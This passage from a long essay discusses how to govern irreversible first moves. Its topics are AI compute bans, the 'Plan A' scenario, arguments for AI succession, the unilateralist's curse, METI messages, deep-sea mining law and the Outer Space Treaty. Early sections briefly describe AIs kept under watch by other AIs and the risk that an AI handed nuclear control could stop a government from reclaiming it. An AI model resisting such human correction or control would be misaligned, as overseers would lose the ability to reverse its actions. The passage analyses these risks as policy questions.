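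Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement that shows what a prohibition might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any AI system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Several of the models they list already exceed the upper limit, and DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that amount. Because better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations, the coalition would also restrict some research. They accept that their plan would sacrifice useful AI and could help authoritarian governments, but think racing ahead would be worse.

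These proposals mainly protect people from AI. Designers might satisfy the institute's first condition by making a superintelligence unable to disobey them. If it were conscious, many people who worry about machine welfare would consider that wrong in itself.

### How Plan A delays superintelligence

The AI Futures Project would let AI become much more capable before pausing. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise have been fully automated. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a contributor to the scenario, the two countries find about 98.5 per cent of the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They then jointly raise the permitted level of AI capability until the mid-2030s, when they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts.

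For the next few years, millions or even billions of these systems work on making a superintelligence that shares human values. People keep them in secure data centres, where other AIs watch them. Around 2040, if the work has succeeded, people give AIs final control over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make everyday policy. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives soon afterwards, but the post says people should give the AIs until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe.

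The scenario's designers do not want to spend fifty years at the earlier stage, because they expect the deal would probably collapse first. A country might also use the missing 1.5 per cent of chips to build a dangerous system in secret, which the designers estimate would take more than a decade. Eventually, better chips and methods could let someone build such a system with ordinary university equipment. Even the shorter delay requires a lot of cooperation, and Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

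Plan A delays superintelligence but not necessarily successor minds. If its human-level systems are conscious, people will have created up to billions of beings with moral claims several years before the handover. The scenario includes sensible protections for these systems: payment, a right to refuse distressing tasks, and storage instead of deletion. But these protections also show how much people might owe such systems before deciding whether they want them to exist.

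Giving AIs control of nuclear weapons might be harder to reverse than anything else in the plan. An AI powerful enough to stop a coup could also stop an elected government from taking back its missiles. Whether it would depends on the values people gave it, so they would need to decide at least those values before the handover.

### The case for AI successors

Some people think that minds better than ours should eventually replace us. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Parents hope their children will outdo them and do not usually see this as defeat. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark recalls Google co-founder Larry Page arguing that digital life is a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and calling Elon Musk "speciesist" for worrying about it.

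Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning, introduced a 2023 talk by saying that we should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for thinking it inevitable: humanity has no single authority that could decide otherwise, researchers will figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at human-level intelligence, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power.

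The first reason describes present conditions, which a treaty could change. Even if succession is inevitable, the parties may be able to choose when it happens and what the successors are like. The comparison with children assumes that the successors will have lives worth living, but if they turn out to be unconscious, humanity will have given up its place to something that cannot enjoy it.

The charge of speciesism is stronger. If an artificial mind can suffer or flourish, the fact that it isn't human is no reason to ignore it, as Metzinger agrees. But this supports treating such minds well once they exist, and does not show that anyone must create them soon. Supporters of succession could accept a delay for research into machine consciousness, but they would find it much harder to accept a permanent ban on creating minds that humans cannot control.

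### Whether not creating a mind wrongs anyone

Supporters of a ban can argue that leaving a mind uncreated does not wrong it. Metzinger notes that possible persons do not suffer, whereas an actual mind in misery would be a victim. On this view, the parties take a moral risk by creating minds but not by waiting.

This is right about who is wronged, but an outcome can be bad even if nobody has a complaint. If everyone alive freely decided to have no children, humanity would end without wronging any of the people who were never born. Many people would still think something valuable had been lost. They could say the same about a universe that might have held trillions of happy digital minds but never did.

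This loss is probably small if the ban is temporary. The parties can create minds in year fifty instead of year three. These may be different minds, but they could have equally good lives. As with settling the galaxies, a delay of decades uses up very little of a future that could last for billions of years, whereas a permanent ban could lose nearly all of it.

A ban can also wrong people who already exist. Someone who is dying might want to continue as a digital mind, and a couple might want a digital child. The parties would have to justify the ban to these people, and could argue, as *Digital minds takeoff scenarios* suggests, that a slower and later arrival of digital minds would probably give society more time to adapt its morals and laws.

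### Leaving the new minds out of the vote

Metzinger opens his paper by observing that future self-conscious machines have no political representation in any country. His proposed ban would keep them from speaking for themselves. If the hundred parties voted in year fifty on whether to create artificial minds, only those who already existed could vote, but any minds they created would have to live with the result.

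Creating some minds early so that they could take part in the deliberation would not be fair, because their creators would choose what they were like. Party 7 could design a billion minds that were glad to exist and wanted more minds like themselves. Their approval would be weak evidence that creating them was right, just as people's approval of a change to their own values is weak evidence that the change was good.

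The parties to the deliberation could appoint people to argue on behalf of the minds they might create, much as Wales has a commissioner for future generations. These advocates would have to guess what the minds would want. They would also have conflicting duties, since minds that would have good lives have an interest in being created, while those that would suffer have an interest in not being created.

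The complaint about exclusion would be much stronger if some existing AI systems were conscious. They would be members of society without a voice, and banning new minds would not help them. The complaint is also stronger against a permanent ban than a temporary one, because present people have a selfish reason to keep the universe's resources for themselves and their descendants. If the ban had an end date, people would have to consider the question again, but they would still have an interest in the outcome.

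## Why some actors move before the others have decided

A party might launch probes during a deliberation because it is reckless or wants to rule everyone else. But careful parties with decent aims could launch too. If the first party to arrive keeps what it finds, each has a reason to go before its rivals. And if many parties can each launch without the others' help, the party most optimistic about launching decides for everyone, even if all of them care only about the common good.

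### Racing for a prize

In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that countries or companies will divide up space by "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs resources first holds them indefinitely. Suppose Party 7 and Party 12 can both reach the same cluster of stars. If both finish deliberating before they go, they will use the cluster well, get 120 from it and take 60 each. If either goes early, the cluster will yield only 80. A party that goes early alone keeps all 80, and if both go early they get 40 each. Party 7's payoff comes first in each cell.

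| | Party 12 waits | Party 12 launches |
|---|---|---|
| Party 7 waits | 60, 60 | 0, 80 |
| Party 7 launches | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

Party 7 gets more by launching, whatever Party 12 does. If Party 12 waits, Party 7 gets 80 by launching and 60 by waiting. If Party 12 launches, Party 7 gets 40 by launching and 0 by waiting. Party 12 can reason the same way, so both launch and get 40, although each would have got 60 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

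A party may launch only because it fears that another will. Suppose breaking ranks would damage Party 7's reputation so badly that launching alone is worth only 50 to it. It would now rather wait, as long as Party 12 waits too. But if Party 12 launches, Party 7 still gets nothing by waiting, so it should launch if it thinks the chance of Party 12 launching is above 20 per cent. If Party 12 is making the same calculation, a false rumour could start a race that neither wants.

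Talk of a ban can also lead a party to launch earlier, much as landowners may rush to build before a new zoning rule. Suppose Party 7 could launch in year three for a payoff of 40, but would rather wait until year ten, when better probes would make the launch worth 60. It should launch in year three if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the others will ban launches before year ten but leave alone any probes already launched.

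### The most optimistic party decides

Actors with no selfish motive can still act when they shouldn't. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some step alone, and each judges independently whether it would be good for everyone. Some will overestimate the step's value and others will underestimate it. Although the average judgement may be about right, the member with the highest estimate determines whether the step is taken. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the person who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

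If launching would be bad, and each of N parties has a probability p of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose twenty of the hundred parties can build probes and each has a 5 per cent chance of making this mistake. The chance that at least one launches is then 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent.

| Parties able to launch | Each has a 1 per cent chance of error | Each has a 5 per cent chance of error |
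|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 5 | 5 per cent | 23 per cent |
| 20 | 18 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 100 | 63 per cent | 99 per cent |

To bring the overall risk for twenty parties down to 5 per cent, each could be wrong only about once in four hundred times. This calculation assumes the parties make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same study, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a launch would be closer to 5 per cent.

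The introduction of rabbits to Australia is a good historical example, because rabbits reproduce, as self-copying probes would. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, but Australia had virtually none until 1859, when a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England. He reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

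### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. They call this the principle of conformity and suggest several ways to follow it.

The parties can share evidence and arguments, which may remove the disagreement. If that fails, or if they can't talk to one another, each can correct its own estimate of the value of launching by asking what it would believe if it knew that everyone else had looked at the question and was less enthusiastic. In one version of the model, a party that alone can act should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero, but if four parties can act, each should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds the typical size of its errors.

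The parties can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for example by majority vote. With twenty parties and a 5 per cent chance of error each, the chance that eleven or more wrongly favour launching is about one in two billion, again assuming independent mistakes. If they cannot hold a vote, each can try to predict its result and act on that prediction.

It is less clear who should vote. If only the parties that can launch vote, this excludes those that never built probes because they thought launching was a bad idea, as well as everyone else who would have to live with the result. A party that intends to launch whatever the outcome has a weak claim to take part, since it is asking others to accept a limit it rejects.

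Requiring everyone's consent would not solve the problem, because the curse also applies to vetoes. If launching would be good, but each of the twenty parties had a veto and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it bad, at least one would block it 64 per cent of the time.

The main objection to the principle is that people who defied their contemporaries have often done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most others with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, adds the nineteenth-century doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, who told colleagues to disinfect their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. The post argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that opponents of an action should point to specific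 harms.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They add that acting alone may have done good in the past because people were otherwise too deferential. Some of the examples don't fit the model, because slaveholders who wanted to stop Tubman were not making an honest mistake about the common good. Semmelweis's case fits better, but hospitals that tried handwashing and disliked it could have stopped. The historical record is therefore better evidence for letting people experiment than for letting one party do something permanent to everyone.

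In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) agrees with the theory but thinks that institutions already deal with many such cases. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because many later tests can catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, for things governments barely regulate, and for small chances of enormous harm. A self-replicating probe fits all three descriptions, and no later test can catch a mistake once the probe is out of reach.

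### Messages to extraterrestrials

People have already taken irreversible steps into space without asking everyone else. In 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a message towards a star cluster about 21,000 light years away. The message included a stick figure of a human and a map of the solar system. Quite a few people were angry that nobody had asked their permission, according to Central Florida Public Media's *What comes next?* (2026). Vox's *A message just arrived from outer space. Can you decode it?* notes that Drake reportedly came to regret sending it.

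In 1983 two astronomers sent a radio message to the star Altair, partly to celebrate the fifteenth anniversary of a Japanese comics magazine. Nobody could recall it, because nothing travels faster than radio waves. Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV* puts Altair 16.7 light years away, so the message arrived in 2000. As in the unilateralist's curse, the astronomers acted because they thought sending a message was a good idea, not because they were racing anyone for a prize.

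In February 2015 a group that included the science fiction writer David Brin and Elon Musk released a statement saying that "a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion must occur before any message is sent". They argued that nobody can predict whether extraterrestrials would be friendly. In The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?*, the astronomer Seth Shostak replies that it is too late to worry. From a hundred light years away, our stray television and radar signals would be between a hundred and a million times too weak for instruments like ours to detect. But our instruments improve about a hundredfold each century, and any civilisation able to threaten us would be at least three centuries ahead of us, so it could probably detect those signals already.

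If Shostak is right, humanity can no longer hide from anyone dangerous, so sending a deliberate message gives up very little. Brin thinks humanity's stray signals are too weak for even advanced civilisations to detect. Neither can easily prove the other wrong, but a single person who agrees with Shostak and has a large transmitter can decide for everyone by sending a message.

Shostak also said that he did not know what test a message would have to pass, and according to The Space Review, humanity is unlikely to reach a worldwide consensus on anything. The second point is a fair criticism of requiring consensus, which would give every objector a veto, but it does not rule out a discussion followed by a majority decision.

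The statement did not stop people from sending messages. In October 2017 METI International, an organisation founded five months after the statement's release, sent a lesson in mathematics and science to a star just over twelve light years away, where it should arrive around 2030. Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) predicts that individuals will become able to send messages that once required a government, which would increase the number of people who could make this decision for everyone.

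The rules have changed little since. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) has ratified the first major overhaul in over fifteen years of its principles for scientists who search for extraterrestrial intelligence. According to *Beyond Disclosure Day*, scientists under the revised principles should still not reply to a signal without broad international consultation, including through the United Nations. But the principles are guidance rather than law, and this rule covers only replies, so it would not have applied to Drake's message, which wasn't a reply. In October 2026 Bill Diamond, who heads the SETI Institute, told Central Florida Public Media that nobody was deliberately sending messages because doing so is so controversial. Disapproval may therefore be restraining people for now, but it prevents messages only if it deters everyone who has a transmitter.

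### Whether trade would undo a head start

An early launch may not give a lasting advantage. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that markets and democratic government reduce such advantages over time. John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners tend to sell resources to people who can make better use of them, and if they hold out for a better price, someone may invent a substitute. If a company still becomes too powerful, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

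Goldstein and Salib are therefore wary of owning space in common or dividing it equally among everyone. People have little incentive to improve what everybody owns, and a buyer who needs a million tiny shares has to bargain with a million owners. Goldstein and Salib prefer clear, medium-sized property rights, even if whoever arrives first gets them. But a first-come rule would also create the incentives in the payoff table, so space might end up with efficient owners only after a damaging race.

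The argument works best inside the solar system. A radio signal travels from the Sun to Neptune in about four hours, so the owners of distant mines could trade with Earth, pay taxes there and obey its courts. But the other parties would have to remain strong enough to enforce a judgment. The American government was far more powerful than Standard Oil, but a party that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors might be more powerful than all governments combined.

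A colony around another star would be much harder to control than Standard Oil, which needed customers and whose owners lived under the government that broke it up. A colony a hundred light years away could make everything it needed using its own star. A court order would take a century to arrive, and the colonists' advantages in defence could make the order impossible to enforce.

Trade with the colony might still be possible. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry about parties that each want as much of the universe as possible, value every extra galaxy equally and do not care when they get it. If two such parties swapped galaxies, one could gain only what the other lost. Goldstein and Salib reply that the parties could still benefit from specialising. For example, one could study propulsion while the other studied computing, and both could then make more efficient use of what they had already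 claimed.

Latecomers with good designs could sell them to the colony by radio. But a seller would wait two hundred years for payment and could not sue if it never came. Trade might give latecomers some influence over distant stars, but not necessarily a fair share of them, and it could not restore a star system that the colonists had already mined.

### Restraint among rivals who meet again

Rivals may hold back if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill applies this argument to slowing down AI and industrial growth. He suggests that the United States could pledge to limit how much new power generation it builds each year. China might then do the same, since almost nobody wants growth fast enough to upset the political order. Each country would probably find out if the other cheated.

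Suppose the payoffs in the table apply every year, with "launches" now meaning "breaks the agreement". A country that cheats gets 80 a year instead of 60 until its rival notices, and 40 instead of 60 every year after that. If the rival notices after a year, the cheat gains 20 and then loses 20 a year, so cheating leaves it worse off if the two countries deal with each other for more than one further year. If the rival takes five years to notice, the cheat gains 100 first, and only the prospect of more than five years of retaliation would deter it. MacAskill also worries that when technology is advancing very quickly, a cheat could get far ahead before its rival found out.

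Launching probes at another star is more like a single round of the game, because Party 12 can't take the stars back the next year. The parties would have to restrain one another during the preparations. This could work if the preparations were large and slow, as they would be for a party taking Mercury apart over three decades. It would work much less well for acts that need only existing equipment. Drake already had a telescope that could send his message, and a laboratory might create a successor mind on computers it already owned before any other party knew it was trying.

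## Whether a framework that says nothing thereby permits

Party 7's lawyers could easily defend a launch in year three. The hundred parties agreed on rules about attacks, basic rights and majority votes, and launching a probe breaks none of them. Whether the launch is therefore permitted depends on what "permitted" means, and is a separate question from whether the other parties may stop it.

### Two kinds of permission

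The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two senses of "permitted" in the chapter "The Analysis of Norms" of *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is weakly permitted when no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted when a rule allows it, which usually means that the rule-maker has considered the act and decided to allow it. Under the hundred parties' framework, launching a probe is only weakly permitted.

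Von Wright once held a simpler view. In his logic of 1951, an act is permitted if nobody has a duty to refrain from it, as Hansen and van der Torre (2008) explain in *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms*. He changed his mind partly because nobody can list every possible act. People keep inventing new ones, and lawmakers had no reason to consider drunkenness before anyone had made alcohol. Until lawmakers consider a new act, the lack of a ban is not evidence that they would approve of it. The drafters of a framework might likewise never have thought about self-replicating probes.

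Åqvist (2008) describes another useful distinction, which the legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin drew between norms and norm-propositions. A norm permits, forbids or requires something, while a norm-proposition reports what some authority has permitted, forbidden or required. "Party 7 may launch" could be either. It is true as a report that no rule forbids launching, but Party 7 would be wrong to present it as permission from the other parties.

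### The closure rule

Some legal systems have a closure rule that permits whatever is not forbidden. It resembles the maxim that there is no crime without a law, which von Wright thinks can be read in two ways. The maxim may only limit punishment, so that a court could not punish Party 7 for something that was not an offence at the time. Or it may itself permit everything the other rules leave out.

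On the second reading, lawmakers can adopt or reject the closure rule, and logic does not require it. If the hundred parties had adopted it, Party 7's launch would be strongly permitted even though nobody had thought about probes. Otherwise, the launch would have no status beyond not being banned.

Cautious parties might prefer the opposite rule, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden. Von Wright points out that this rule is contradictory if it applies to inaction as well as action. If no rule permitted Party 7 to launch or to refrain from launching, both would be forbidden. Applying the rule only to actions avoids the contradiction, but it would also stop people from using a new medicine until the parties had voted on it. The parties could limit the rule to acts that foreclose options, but their framework would then contain a rule that covers launches.

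### Three international court decisions

International courts have disagreed about how to treat silence in the law. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks. Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law allowing the prosecution. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice decided that France had to identify a rule against it, because courts cannot presume restrictions on the independence of states. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case.

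The court's successor, the International Court of Justice, was less definite in 1996, when the UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found no specific authorisation and no comprehensive ban. They concluded that using such weapons would generally break the laws of war, but said they could not decide whether it would be lawful for a state whose survival was at stake. If they had fully accepted the closure rule, they would have had to call the use lawful in that extreme case unless they found a ban that applied to it.

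In 2010 the court returned to the older approach. The General Assembly had asked whether Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia was "in accordance with international law". *The "Old Tired" Lotus Principle in the Kosovo Case* (2010) explains that the judges took this to mean whether any rule prohibited the declaration. They found none, so they concluded that the declaration was in accordance with the law.

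Judge Bruno Simma accepted the result but criticised this reasoning in the *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010). He argued that acts which are not prohibited can range from "tolerated" to "permissible" to "desirable", and that tolerating an act means only treating it as not illegal. He also thought the court should have considered whether international law can be deliberately silent on matters that states have not yet regulated, or never will. Such silence differs from a case in which judges cannot work out what the law is.

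Simma's view fits the hundred parties better than the *Lotus* judgment does. The parties left the stars out of their framework so that they could decide about them later, and treating that omission as approval would defeat its purpose. The *Lotus* presumption also protects independence, but a launch by one party that forecloses options reduces what the other ninety-nine are free to do. Still, Simma's view gives the others no rule against launching, so if Party 7 has a probe ready, it can launch without acting illegally.

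### How silence can protect the launcher

Suppose Party 12 learns that Party 7 will launch within a week. It asks Party 7 to wait, and Party 7 refuses. There is no time to vote, so Party 12 sends drones to disable the rocket on its pad, hurting nobody. Because Party 12 has attacked another party, the framework requires the others to punish it. If Party 12 had done nothing, Party 7 would have launched and nobody would have been punished.

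The argument that silence favours the first mover generalises from this case:

1. The framework forbids force between parties.
2. It does not list launching as a wrong.
3. Once a party is ready to launch, others can stop it only by force.
4. So the parties must punish anyone who stops a launch, but not the launcher.
5. So the framework protects the first mover.

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished a bare liberty from a claim, which other people's duties protect. If two people see a coin on the pavement, each is at liberty to pick it up, but neither has a duty to let the other have it. Someone with a coin in their pocket has a claim to it, because other people have a duty not to take it. Von Wright makes a similar distinction between tolerating an act and also forbidding others to prevent it.

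The framework doesn't mention launches, so Party 7 has only a bare liberty to launch. The others have no duty to help and may obstruct it by any means the rules allow. The ban on force turns this liberty into something close to a protected claim, because it rules out the most effective way of stopping a launch. The third premise is therefore decisive, together with the assumption that disabling an empty rocket counts as an attack.

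The third premise is sometimes false. If Party 7 needs fuel from Party 12 or a loan from Party 30, the party it depends on can stop the launch by refusing, and the framework doesn't protect Party 7 from such a refusal. But a refusal can't stop a party that makes everything itself, so the ban on force gives the most protection to the parties that are hardest to influence in other ways.

The parties could also decide that disabling a probe is not an attack, but then anyone could wreck a rival's factory and claim it was about to build probes. A framework meant to keep the peace can hardly let each party judge that for itself. It would be safer to keep the ban on force and add a rule about launches.

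The ban on force does treat everyone equally, as Party 7 might reply, in that it would protect any other party's launch too, but in year three nobody else can launch. I think the argument shows that a peace rule combined with silence is not neutral in its effects. It does not show that the parties have approved of launching. This could matter afterwards, because Party 7 could not claim that the others had agreed to let it keep whatever it found.

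### Whether the parties can keep silence neutral

Defenders of a silent framework can say that its silence is only provisional, because the parties can ban launches by majority vote as soon as someone seems likely to attempt one. This works only if the other parties notice the preparations in time to vote.

The parties could also refuse to recognise the results of a first move, for instance by announcing that nobody gains ownership of a star by reaching it first. An act can be lawful without having the effects its author wants. *Note on the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Kosovo* observes that the judges expressly gave no opinion on whether Kosovo had become a state, and did not address the legal effects of other countries recognising it.

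Refusing recognition would discourage a party that wanted to sell what it found or borrow money against it. But a self-sufficient colony around another star would not need anyone to recognise it. Refusal also would not deter a party that launched because it believed a populated galaxy would be good for everyone, since it would get what it wanted without recognition.

A better reply is to give some body the authority to decide cases that the rules do not cover. If this body could order an immediate halt and enforce it, Party 12 would not have to choose between attacking Party 7 and watching it launch. The framework would then specify who decides whether anyone should settle space, while leaving that question open. The parties would also need to agree on what happens while the body deliberates, because if Party 7 may go ahead after two years without a decision, anyone who wants it to launch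 has a reason to prevent one.

### Seabed mining

The deep seabed is the closest real example, because countries set up a body to decide about it and then failed to agree on the rules. Companies want to collect nodules from the ocean floor, four to six kilometres down. These potato-sized lumps contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They take millions of years to form, so nobody can replace the ones a company removes.

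In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared that countries and companies must not exploit the resources of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction until there was an international regime for it. It added that no claim to any part of the area should be recognised. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, and the United States voted against it. Such resolutions are not normally binding.

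While countries were still negotiating a treaty, the United States passed a law in 1980 allowing it to license its own citizens to mine the international seabed. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) says the law was meant to be interim.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the international seabed the common heritage of humankind. No country may claim any of it, and the International Seabed Authority controls mining there. The Convention came into force in 1994, but the United States has not joined. The Authority has adopted rules for exploration but has not finished those for commercial mining.

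A related 1994 agreement contains the "two-year rule". If a member country says that one of its companies intends to apply to mine, the Authority's council has two years to finish the rules. If it misses the deadline, it must still consider an application. The Pacific island nation of Nauru (now Naoero) triggered this rule in 2021, and the council did not finish in time. TRT World's *UN to accept applications from firms that want to mine ocean's floor* reports a draft decision to let companies apply from 9 July 2023.

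The two-year rule prevents opponents of mining from blocking it by never finishing the rules. But it also means continued disagreement no longer clearly favours waiting. Members could still argue about whether to delay or reject an application, and they planned further talks on this before the deadline. The Authority had still not approved any commercial mining when its council met in March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026).

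The Metals Company, the Canadian firm behind Nauru's move, then looked for a way around the Authority. Nauru sponsors the firm's subsidiary Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI). In March 2025 the firm's American subsidiary announced that it would apply to mine under American law. IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records the reply of the Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, that "any unilateral action on deep-sea mining would constitute a violation of international law". In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make such mining easier.

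In January 2026 the American ocean agency, NOAA, began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit at the same time. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day. Legal 500 reports that it wanted to mine about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in its earlier plans, and that the area partly overlaps ones its sister companies are exploring under contracts with the Authority.

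The American position resembles the *Lotus* argument. According to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026), the government regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, which it can license its citizens to exercise. It sees no rule against this because the United States is not bound by the Convention as a treaty. Critics reply that the Authority's exclusive control has become customary international law, which can bind countries that never signed. Legal 500 says that American licensing "arguably" breaks that law. In July 2026 members of the Authority discussed asking an international tribunal for an opinion on mining outside the Convention.

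The unfinished rules have worked much like a ban for companies that stay within the system, while the firm with another route has moved ahead. IISD reports that many contractors have spent much less on exploration than they planned, which they blame on the lack of rules for commercial mining.

The Authority has struggled to respond. Its council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations, and NORI and a sister company sponsored by Tonga took the Authority to the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious cases brought there. On 18 July 2026, the chamber issued temporary orders directing the Authority to handle the inquiry and the extension of NORI's contract separately, with due process in each. Greenpeace (2026) notes that the judges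 did not decide whether the Authority had violated NORI's rights or order it to extend the contract.

Two days later, the International Seabed Authority (2026) extended NORI's exploration contract for five years. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) says the company had met all the criteria for renewal. NORI therefore kept exclusive exploration rights under the international system while its sister company sought permission to mine outside that system. The decision concerned exploration, which the rules expressly allow, but it shows how hard it is for an authority to use existing rules against conduct their drafters did not anticipate.

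Chile, France, Palau and Fiji were among the countries calling for a moratorium in 2023, and by the end of July 2026, 46 countries were. In the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), campaigner Alejandro Olivera said that the Authority should not hand over the seabed piece by piece "to whichever company can move fastest and push hardest". Other members want to start mining and are worried about the delays. The July session ended without agreement on the rules.

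Two American environmental groups also sued NOAA on 30 September for approving an exploration application without publishing studies of its likely effects, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on its licence and permit for international waters (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Later that month, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reported that a company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. But those leases cover American federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction.

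The case supports the claim that silence can favour a first mover, but it also shows that refusing to recognise results can matter. The Metals Company needs partners, and according to Greenpeace, the Swiss-Dutch company Allseas has agreed to provide its technology and infrastructure. Legal 500 warns that companies involved in American-licensed mining could face legal trouble under other countries' laws. A self-replicating probe would not depend on a partner like Allseas in this way.

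### The Outer Space Treaty

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already covers most of what Party 7 might do, and every country able to reach space has joined it. It bars countries from appropriating territory in space by declaring sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. But the treaty does not define "appropriation", as Sandler (2025) notes in *Governing Outer Space*, so it is unclear whether a company that mines an asteroid may own and sell the metal.

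Some countries filled this gap with their own laws. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell resources they obtain in space, and Luxembourg recognised similar rights in 2017. In 2020 NASA awarded contracts to a Japanese company and its Luxembourg subsidiary to collect and sell lunar soil. The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles that 59 countries had signed by December 2025, also say that extracting resources is not in itself a claim to territory.

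Supporters argue that such laws and contracts are creating a new rule of customary law. For this to happen, countries would have to act consistently and believe that the law requires or allows what they do. Sandler thinks the basis for such a rule is still narrow and contested, because many countries disagree. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have settled the question the other way by extending the ban on appropriation to resources, but only a handful of countries ratified it, none of them able to reach space. Meanwhile, companies can plan to mine under laws that friendly governments wrote.

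The treaty has no special rules for missions to other stars, but its general rules apply there too. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) explains that a government must authorise and continually supervise its companies' space activities. A private group therefore could not lawfully send a probe without some government's approval. However, the treaty does not require that government to ask any other country first, and it is unclear how anyone could supervise a probe several light years away.

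Countries must also avoid the "harmful contamination" of other worlds. A probe that turned an asteroid into copies of itself might violate this rule, but the treaty does not define how much change is harmful. Existing guidelines limit the microbes a spacecraft may carry but do not limit how many machines it may build.

The treaty also protects ownership of objects that people launch into space, including those they build on another world. Party 7 could not own an asteroid, but if this protection covers a probe's copies, it could own the machines it had made from the asteroid. Anyone who destroyed those machines to save what was left would be damaging Party 7's property. This is the same problem as the rocket on its pad, but under a treaty already in force.

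Sandler proposes that the countries in the treaty meet regularly to agree on what its terms mean, as countries do under the UN climate convention. They could then define "appropriation" without formally amending the treaty, which would be very difficult with more than 110 members. They could also discuss replicating probes before anyone can build one. But a country that already benefits from the treaty's vagueness would have little reason to agree to a definition, and even less once its probes had left.

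## Whether a moratorium is itself a substantive choice

If having no rule on launches favours whoever can launch first, the other ninety-nine parties can agree in year three to ban launches until the vote in year fifty. Party 7 might reply that the ban is itself a substantive choice, because it means nobody will settle the stars for forty-seven years, and some of the parties wanted that outcome from the start.

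### The argument that a ban takes sides

Party 7's lawyers could put the complaint like this:

1. A moratorium burdens some people and some values more than others.
2. The parties cannot write one without a list of forbidden acts, and they disagree about what belongs on it.
3. Somebody needs enough power to enforce it.
4. It changes the society that will later decide whether to end it.
5. So parties that adopt a moratorium settle some of the questions they had agreed to leave open.

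The first premise is plainly true of launches. A group that believes it has a religious duty to spread life would have to neglect that duty for two generations. Party 7, the only party with a lead, would also lose it. If thirty other parties have learned to build probes by year fifty, the ban will have given them time to catch up. Calling that fair, as many people would, relies on a view about who should own the stars.

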